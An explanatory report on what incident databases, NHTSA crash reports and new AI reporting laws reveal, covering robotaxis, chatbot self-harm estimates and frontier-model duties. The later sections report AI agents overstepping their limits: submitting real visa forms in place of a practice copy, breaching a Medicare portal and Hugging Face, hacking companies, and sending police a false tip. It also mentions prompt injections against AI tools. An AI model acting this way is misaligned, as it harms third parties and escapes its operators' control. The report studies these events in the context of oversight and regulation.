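The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely two series rise and fall together. For each month, the analyst works out how many standard deviations each count is above or below its own average, then multiplies the two figures. The average of these products is *r*. It is 1 if the two series move together perfectly, −1 if they move in exactly opposite ways, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here *r* was 0.123 and its square was 0.015, so the news-based count accounts for about 1.5 percent of the monthly variation in reported collisions. With this few months, a correlation that small could easily be due to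 chance. The researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months, in case news reports lagged behind the collisions. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, which was still not statistically significant.

For the second comparison, the researchers sorted the months into six phases modelled on the course of an epidemic, in which harm is absent from the record, rare, rapidly expanding, common and uncontrolled, common but contained, or rare because countermeasures work. They used a fixed rule based on the level of the count and its recent trend. They applied the rule to each series separately and checked how often the phases matched.

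Some matches will happen by luck. If one series is in "rapid expansion" in 20 percent of months and the other in 30 percent, they will coincide there in about 6 percent of months even if they have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The phases matched in 13 months (15.3 percent), compared with about eight (9.7 percent) expected by chance, so κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

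Kappa is a strict test here. The news-based series had no incidents in 46 of the months, which automatically put them in the first phase, while California recorded at least one collision every month. Those 46 months, more than half of those compared, therefore could not have matched. The phases are also sensitive to the thresholds that define them. Moving one threshold shifted 26 of the 128 months in the full news-based series between "contained" and "uncontrolled".

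More seriously, the two series don't cover the same events. The 75 incidents come from several states and include some involving Teslas that a human was supervising. One concerns a navigation app that directed drivers towards a wildfire, and another concerns claims that Tesla had misrepresented its software. Some of the disagreement between the series must come from this mismatch, and it would have been fairer to match the cases before comparing them.

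Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, after one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Its reported collisions in California fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But the news-based count for the whole industry rose slightly over the following six months, which the researchers attribute to the burst of coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but anyone judging the suspension by the news-based count would have seen no sign that it worked.

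Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles driven and found a rate of 1.67 per million miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024 (39 incidents in 23.4 million miles). The rate declined over those four years, and they suggest that more driving, rather than worse safety, explains the number of incidents. But the p-value for the decline was 0.27, so a slope at least that steep would occur about a quarter of the time even if there were no trend. Their explanation is plausible, but there are too few data to confirm it.

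### Can experts rescue the data?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a formula cannot identify the right phase from news-based counts, but that a panel of well-informed people could. To show this, they excluded the Tesla cases, focused on California and read the underlying reports. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, an injury crash involving a Cruise car in June 2022 that revealed a second large operator, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They ignored the companies' own safety reports to see what they could learn from the database alone.

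This shows that the reports contain useful information that monthly totals leave out, such as the company and the place. It is weak evidence that a panel would work, because no panel met. The researchers read the reports themselves, and they already knew what had happened to Cruise. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in risk come from changes in the number of miles driven. Under that assumption, they could not have detected a software update that made the cars more dangerous, which is one of the main things a safety regulator needs to find. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment and not in underlying risk.

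A proper test would take fairly few resources. Several panels could each read the same incident reports without seeing California's collision data, date the changes in risk, and assign the phases. Kappa would measure how well the panels agreed with each other and with the collision data. If they agreed with each other but not with the collision data, they would probably be repeating what the newspapers had emphasized.

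### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues start from a precise question instead of a database. It takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject (the people, conversations or machines at risk), O is the opportunity for harm, R is the event to count, and T is the period. For chatbots and self-harm, the question is: among conversations between US users and chatbots (S) in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (O), in how many does the chatbot encourage these or fail to discourage them (R) in a calendar year (T)?

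The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available evidence:

- **Tier 1** is direct measurement, such as official crash filings.
- **Tier 2** combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics.
- **Tier 3** asks experts for a plausible range.
- **Tier 4** is to abstain, either because the experts can't agree or because their range spans more than a factor of 100.

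The overall confidence is that of the weaker estimate. If exposure comes from a guess, a perfect count of harm doesn't help much.

Finally, the analyst compares the changes in exposure and in harm per use. The result is one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

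If either change is too small or too uncertain to judge, the trend is "unclassifiable". None of the labels describes the size of the problem, so a harm labelled "mitigating" can still injure more people every year.

Incident databases have only a small part in this method. They supply a floor, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number already on record. A language model searches the records for matches, and its judgements agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. (For chatbot cases, the average kappa was 0.81 between model and humans and 0.68 among the humans, though only four people took part.)

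### The chatbot case, step by step

No public source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate. They multiplied ChatGPT's weekly users by the share in the United States, about 18 percent, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots to scale the result up to all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that percentage, 34 million users have about 51,000 such conversations a week. Adding up the weeks gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

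They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired replies to get 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations. The rate therefore fell from 60 to about 33 percent, and the trajectory is "mitigating". The estimate depends on these assumptions:

- Users of other chatbots raise suicidal thoughts as often as ChatGPT users, and get undesired replies as often.
- The 0.15 percent, which OpenAI published in October 2025, holds for every week of both years.
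- Shares of web traffic match shares of users, and other chatbots have the same proportion of Americans.
- Each such user has one relevant conversation a week.
- Chatbots reply in real conversations as they did in OpenAI's tests, which used "challenging" examples.
- Most people use the default model, and it behaved the same way in early 2024, before the first model for which OpenAI gave figures.

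Many of these affect the rate less than they seem to, because dividing harm by exposure gives back the share of undesired replies. An error in the number of Americans or in the 0.15 percent cancels out if it is the same in both years. If the test conversations were twice as hard as real ones, both rates would be too high, but the improvement would remain.

Applying OpenAI's figures to every chatbot is riskier, because the company's share of users fell from around 80 to around 60 percent over the two years. If every other company's chatbot had stayed at 60 percent undesired replies throughout 2025, the overall rate would have fallen to a little over 40 percent instead of 33. The downward trend therefore holds even if other companies' chatbots did not improve, as long as they did not get much worse. This assumes that OpenAI's tests of its own models reflect what happened in real conversations,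 which nobody outside the company can check.

The yearly totals also don't show that harm, though higher in 2025 than in 2024, was falling steeply by the end of 2025. A monthly calculation from the same inputs gives roughly 640,000 harmful conversations in July and 130,000 in December. The December figure is about the same as the one for January 2024, although use had grown sevenfold in between. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

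The weight of 58.6 percent for "mitigating" comes from a simulation that drew many random combinations of estimates, assuming that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. "Mitigating" came out in about 82 percent of draws and "escalating" in about 14 percent. The difference, a little under 70 percent, was the total weight shared among all four trajectories, and the rest went to "unclassifiable". Subtracting the two figures deliberately penalizes mixed evidence, so 58.6 percent is not the probability that the rate fell. The factors of two and 1.5 were also rough judgements, so the decimal place is not meaningful.

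The incident databases had almost no influence on this result. For 2025, the floor from the AI Incident Database was 10,014 harms, about 0.25% of the estimated 4 million. The researchers mention that the floor, like their estimate, rose between the two years. But their own rule is not to infer a trend from the floor if either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two.

The method gives a clearer answer when the harm figure comes from an official source. For robotaxis, Mengesha and colleagues used 537 official crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. The crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and the method gave "mitigating" 91 percent of the weight, even though the researchers treated the mileage as no more certain than the number of chatbot conversations.

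### What the databases are good for

News reports can show that something has happened, and one well-documented case is enough, just as De Haven needed only one survivor to show that a person could survive a fall. According to Atherton's list for summer 2026, someone hid instructions in a Brazilian court petition to manipulate the AI tool reading it, and someone else used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. Few people would have thought to test for either. But most of the list's titles include the word "reportedly", so an engineer should read the underlying evidence before redesigning anything.

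The reports can also show how a harm happened. In March 2026 a delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. Two days later another company's robot hit a bus shelter in the same city. We can't calculate a crash rate from these two crashes, but they give every maker of delivery robots a reason to test whether its robots detect glass.

The databases also help show how varied AI incidents are. The same list covers invented quotations in court filings, cloned voices in fake kidnappings, a robotaxi that drove into floodwater, and a system that misread graduates' names at a college ceremony. A company planning its safety tests could use the list to find risks it had overlooked. But the number of entries for each risk would be a poor guide to how much testing it deserves.

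If a database contains no incidents of a particular kind, that is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare. The rule of three puts an upper limit on the rate of an event that hasn't been observed, but only when analysts know how much the systems were used and would have heard of every case. Neither condition holds here. The counts also can't show which company is safest. Waymo appears often partly because its cars drive so many miles, and a less popular service could have fewer recorded incidents but a higher rate per mile.

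Mengesha and colleagues add that some harms are too common or too private to report one by one. Non-consensual sexual deepfakes are common enough for population surveys to detect, and only the user and the company see most conversations with AI systems about suicide. Researchers need surveys and platform data to find out how often these harms occur, because adding more articles to incident databases would not be enough.

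## What do mandatory crash reports reveal about automated vehicles?

A regulator can order companies to report crashes instead of waiting for journalists to notice them. NHTSA did this in June 2021 with its Standing General Order. The order covers vehicles with an automated driving system, which does all the driving within set conditions, and vehicles with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. According to Carrier Management (2026), the order's database is the only national collection of crashes involving self-driving vehicles.

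NHTSA wanted early warning of defects, but its older rules gave it little information about automation, according to its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). Under those rules, manufacturers reported some deaths and injuries once a quarter, and only if someone had already alleged a defect. The reports did not identify which vehicles had automation.

### Who has to report, and when

The order applies only to the companies it names. In May 2026 it named 106, including car makers, software developers and robotaxi operators. Car owners do not have to report anything.

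NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) set the basic test, which still applies. A company must report certain crashes on US public roads if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact, which would otherwise go unreported. A vehicle can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes so abruptly that a van swerves into a lamp post. A customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company hasn't verified the claim.

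NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed many of the other requirements from 16 June 2025:

| | Original order, June 2021 | Third amendment, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user is involved | The same, but the pedestrian or cyclist must be struck, and towing counts only for automated driving systems |
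| Deadline for these | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days, with updates if important facts change |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All of them, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the hitting |
| Several companies share responsibility | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| Month without crashes | Company must confirm this | No report |

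The longer deadline probably did little harm. Companies had needed staff on call at weekends to meet the one-day limit, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. NHTSA also says that most companies contact it directly after the worst crashes anyway.

The damage threshold matters more for statistics. Before June 2025, an operator had to report a crash in which a car scraped the bumper of its robotaxi at a red light and caused $600 of damage, but it no longer has to. A fall in reported crashes that summer could therefore come entirely from the new rule, so analysts should not run a trend line across the change.

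NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for driver assistance, but the driver assistance reports are much less complete. Private owners drive most cars with driver assistance, and a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

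The amended order runs for three years, until April 2028. US agencies also need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information of this kind, and the previous approval, from March 2023, was for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA requested three more years in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Most of the 14 comments it had received supported the extension but proposed changes, and NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to change it.

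### What the public record leaves out

The original order and its third amendment both let companies claim that three parts of a report are confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative describing the crash. NHTSA sees the full report, so these claims restrict only what everyone else can read. NHTSA withholds the text until its chief counsel accepts or rejects the claim.

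If a report hides whether a crash happened within the vehicle's operating conditions, readers can't tell whether the car failed at something it was supposed to handle or whether the company should ask why it was driving there at all. Without a narrative, they may also be unable to tell whether the automated car caused the crash or another driver ran into it.

The software version is the most important field for judging whether old crashes are still informative. Suppose a company runs two versions in the same month, each in half its cars, and reports ten crashes. If nine involved the old version, the update has probably made the cars safer, but if nine involved the new one, the company should consider withdrawing it. The public record is the same in both cases because the version is hidden. The month of each crash is public, which would help if the company updated every car at once and announced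 the date. But companies can introduce software gradually, and after a few years outsiders can't tell how many of the recorded crashes involved software that is still in use.

NHTSA wants monthly rather than quarterly reports partly because these systems change rapidly, including through over-the-air updates. Hiding the system's version deprives outside researchers of much of the benefit of such frequent reports.

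The order doesn't collect mileage or the number of vehicles either. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to add mileage because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency can ask a company for mileage once it is investigating. That is coherent for an agency that looks for defects, but mileage would also help investigators decide where to look first, because a cluster of crashes is more worrying in a fleet that has driven very little.

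California has required more since 2014. Companies testing automated vehicles there must file the mileage that Abraham and colleagues used and report, within ten days, any collision that causes injury or damage, however slight. The main weakness of these reports is that they include damage as minor as a scratched bumper, which a human driver would hardly ever report to the police. California's collision rate for automated cars is therefore not directly comparable with police figures for human drivers.

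### Cruise: an incomplete report

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging, although Cruise staff already knew about it.

In Haddon's terms, Cruise reported the crash phase but left out the start of the post-crash phase. The omitted part contained the most important information about Cruise's software, because any car might have hit a woman thrown in front of it, but few human drivers would have driven on with her underneath.

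California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount compared with the billions General Motors was spending on Cruise. Losing its permits and the public's trust did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

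Some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of reports, but it refused in May 2026 because checking first would delay the information and add to the burden. It says it compares the reports with police records, media coverage and consumer complaints. The Cruise case partly supports both sides. Officials discovered the omission within weeks, but they were investigating a notorious crash with video and several agencies involved. A misleading report about a minor collision would be much less likely to attract that attention.

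### Tesla: reports without a story

For years, Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for its crash narratives. This mattered more after June 2025, when it started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. The public record showed that its robotaxis had crashed but did not include Tesla's explanation of how.

Tesla's crash narratives became public in May 2026, ten months after the first of the Austin crashes. This suggests that protecting trade secrets did not require withholding whole narratives, although the information may also have lost its commercial value by then. It also loses much of its safety value over ten months, because the company may have replaced the software several times.

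NHTSA instructs companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow and to bracket the specific words they want withheld from a crash narrative. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that companies withhold entire narratives anyway. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to forbid this and questioned why companies may withhold road names when other crash databases include them.

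Tesla has also submitted reports late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry because many had arrived several months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A five-day deadline starts when the company receives notice of a crash, so reports can still arrive long after the crash if the company's own systems fail to pass the notice on.

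### Avride: sixteen crashes and a recall

The order worked well in the case of Avride, a self-driving vehicle company. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes, and Avride recalled its software that August.

Sixteen crashes are too few to measure a crash rate precisely, even when the mileage is known, but investigators don't need one to look for a defect. If several crashes happen in a similar way, investigators can ask the company for its data and find out why.

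The investigation led to a recall in three months, much faster than with air bags, partly because a single company controlled all the affected software. The reports were useful because they let NHTSA act on a small number of crashes while the software that caused them was still in use.

Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the new software works. NHTSA records recalls in a separate system, so the crash reports don't show which fix a vehicle had received. If Avride withholds the software version, a crash in September could have involved either the old software or the new.

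### Does Waymo crash less than human drivers?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Its researchers used that data in a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Like Bohlin at Volvo, the researchers were assessing their employer's product.

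In a later outside check, the IIHS report *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared automated vehicle crashes from the federal reports with human drivers' crashes from state police databases. Making the two sets comparable was the hard part. The researchers first excluded a quarter of the separate incidents because they did not happen on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. They then excluded 78 percent of the remaining crashes, which they judged to be milder than those people typically report to the police, leaving only about one in six of the separate incidents.

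Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile.

The Waymo cars covered about 50 million miles, so the rate implies roughly 64 crashes. Chance could shift that number by about 25 percent in either direction, but even at the top of the range, Waymo's rate would be about 60 percent below the human rate.

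A bigger uncertainty is whether the researchers excluded the right crashes as too minor to count. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 to create the whole difference. That seems unlikely, especially as Waymo has a similar advantage in injury crashes, which depend less on this judgement. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should, so the police figures for them are too low.

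Results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police.

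The IIHS study's analysis is independent, but its data came from Waymo, which wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. There is no evidence that Waymo did either dishonestly, and many injury crashes would be hard to hide because other people were involved. Still, nobody outside the company can properly check the mileage, and a 10 percent error in it would change the crash rate by about 10 percent.

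Several other criticisms concern what the comparison means:

- **Human drivers are a low bar.** Streetsblog USA makes this objection. The human average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding, so a robotaxi can beat it and still be more dangerous than a sober, careful driver.
- **The study can't settle the question of deaths.** Human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 50 million miles, and that distance is less than a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's minimum for a test based on deaths.
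- **The data are old.** They end in December 2024, and the study came out 19 months later. Going by the mileage estimates of Mengesha and colleagues, robotaxis have done most of their driving since then, with newer software.
- **Some dangers aren't crashes.** In July 2026 NHTSA told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may do serious harm without hitting anything, and then the crash record has no entry for it.

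Together, the two studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers up to the end of 2024. They don't show that other companies' cars are equally safe. The last two objections also mean that researchers need to keep measuring Waymo's crash rate, which IIHS could do much faster with better federal data.

### What would better reporting cost?

Companies object to the reporting burden. In its *Public Comments* (2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car makers' trade group, questioned NHTSA's estimates of the burden and asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA estimates two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year in total, down from 31,319 under the previous version. That comes to about $2.4 million in staff time, or roughly $23,000 per company. A few companies file most of the reports and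 pay much more, but the burden still looks modest for businesses that put experimental vehicles on public roads.

Reporting mileage would add little to companies' reporting burden. IIHS wants them to report it every month for each location. If each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report on automated driving systems spent two hours a month on this, total reporting time would rise by 1,608 hours a year, or about 8 percent. A company operating in many cities might need longer. IIHS also proposes dropping or simplifying reports of the mildest crashes, which could save more time than the mileage reports would take. Mileage for driver assistance would be harder to collect because some privately owned cars don't record or transmit enough data.

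The argument about trade secrets is more difficult. When the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA to obtain withheld crash information, Tesla told the court in 2025 that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked. Tesla is probably right, but passengers, researchers and other road users also need to know whether one version crashes more than another. Replacing version names with codes would protect the names and let outsiders group crashes by version. Competitors could still compare the versions, though, so the regulator has to decide whether Tesla's interest or the public's matters more.

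The case for disclosure seems stronger on public roads. People who share the road with an experimental car have not agreed to the experiment and can't choose a safer version of the car. State governments also have a practical interest, since they register vehicles and send police and ambulances to crashes. Yet NHTSA says federal law prevents it from sharing confidential fields even with them. A company might reasonably keep its sensor design or source code secret, but there seems to be little reason to keep a street name confidential. NHTSA can reject weak confidentiality claims, and it could do so faster.

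Voluntary disclosure won't supply the missing mileage data, because the companies with the best safety records gain the most from publishing, while those with worse crash rates have good reason not to. Waymo already publishes its mileage and supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). If only the safest companies publish, people will judge the whole industry by those companies' records.

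## What must AI developers report, and what stays private?

California and the European Union require developers of the most powerful AI models to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The reporting threshold is much higher than for vehicles. The AI laws mostly concern deaths, injuries and comparably serious harm, while a robotaxi company may have to report a crash that causes $1,000 of damage.

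### The duties compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers have to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains access to the model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to a death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
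- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes a death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

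Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur without harming anyone. Amendments narrowed some of the other categories to events that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York first planned its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but adopted California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions as closely tracking those of the other two states.

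The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run power grids. Both use the term "serious incident", which means a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

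| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Reports exempt; yearly summary from 2028 | January 2027 |
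| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Reports exempt; yearly summary by 2029 | January 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident with a powerful general-purpose model | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish | August 2025 |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | No general duty to publish | Planned for August 2026, now uncertain |

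The three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour deadline can start running as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's rule makes it harder to delay a report by keeping an internal investigation open.

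The Illinois publication rules in the table come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May. The governor signed the law on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois Senate Democrats confirm that the law includes the 72-hour deadline and the two recipients.

It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, expected the Commission's guidelines on it to take effect in August 2026. But the amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so its date may not have moved. Even so, it probably has little practical effect until the rules that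 define high-risk systems apply.

The penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. California's maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue.

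### What the reports contain

California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. New York's list is the same. Neither list includes the version of the model involved or how much people were using it, so even a regulator with every report could not calculate an incident rate for each version.

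The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks for much more. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign it report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. They send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

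The public will see very little of this. California's reporting rules, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempt incident reports from public-records requests and provide only for an anonymized yearly summary that omits trade secrets and security details. An incident in February 2027 might not appear in the New York or California summaries until January 2028, or in the Illinois one until January 2029. At the seven-week median that Epoch AI measured, at least six newer models would have taken the lead by January 2028. If only one or two incidents qualify in a year, officials may also have to remove most of the useful detail to hide which company was involved.

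### What Washington asked for in October 2026

The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it chose Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these steps and the guidance published the next day by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

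The guidance is voluntary, and the task force's "must" has little legal force so far. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report these events.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the rules or safeguards its operator had set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near miss" is an event that is not a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These definitions have a much lower threshold than the state laws. An agent that escapes from a test environment and affects nothing else has caused a control incident, although road-safety researchers would call that a near miss.

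Hoefer's main example is a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

The guidance excludes cases where an adversary directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Those cases have different remedies from control incidents, but investigators often won't know at first whether an adversary was involved. A company that reports only confirmed control incidents could therefore report them weeks late. The task force's planned process partly avoids this problem because it also covers hacks and other breaches.

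Companies following the guidance would keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, look for the root cause, and strengthen the controls before restarting the system. They could also share incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

A federal system could eventually replace some of the state reports. All three state laws let officials accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own. New York would still get copies of the federal reports, but California's law doesn't require copies.

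### Three clocks

The first report of an AI agent's action can be late because the developer takes time to notice what happened, to tell someone, or both. Three cases in which at least one of these delays was long became public in 2026.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unclear | About a month, to the Australian government |
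| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false homicide tip | About two months (July to late September) | One or two weeks (early October) |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Unclear | Nearly two months until Google told the public |

The Gemini figure measures the time to public disclosure, and the companies or the lab may have known earlier. Fischer and Presta report that Google disclosed the hacks only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

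A reporting deadline would have helped most in the Medicare case. OpenAI waited for its internal investigation to finish and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Under the state laws, a company can share preliminary findings in a short first report and amend it later.

In the Philadelphia case, police complained about the delay in both detecting and reporting the tip. Most of the delay came before detection. A 72-hour deadline starting in late September would have saved perhaps a week out of more than two months. Anthropic could have shortened the rest only by noticing sooner what its model had done, which depends on monitoring rather than reporting law.

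The state laws send most reports to a state agency, which does not have to pass them on to the hacked company or the foreign government. A developer could therefore have met the reporting deadline without Australia being informed.

Three cases can't show what delay is typical, especially as nobody can measure the delay for events that developers still haven't noticed.

### Why these events may not count

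None of the three cases clearly qualifies as a critical safety incident. The Medicare breach is not known to have injured anyone or caused close to a billion dollars of damage, so it could qualify only under the category for deceiving the developer. An agent can hack a website without deceiving its own developer, and any deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The false tip could have led to a violent arrest, but unless someone was hurt, it would probably fall outside the definition too.

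California officials applied the same test to the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They said the attack didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout had clearly met the threshold by the end of November 2026. If that continues, California's first yearly summary could list no incidents, even though AI agents broke into several organizations during the year.

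OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation in October. OpenAI may not have been required to report the attack, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious harm to property. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The investigation may settle how far the duty to report extends, which would matter more for future cases than any finding about this one.

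Some harms also build up from events that look minor on their own. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite an AI-assisted cyberattack, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless. They argue that the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 treat an incident as a single occurrence involving a single system, so an attack like this would not clearly be reportable. The draft also gave users and researchers no structured way to report. California does better on this point, because Cal OES invites confidential reports from the public as well as from developers through the portal on its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

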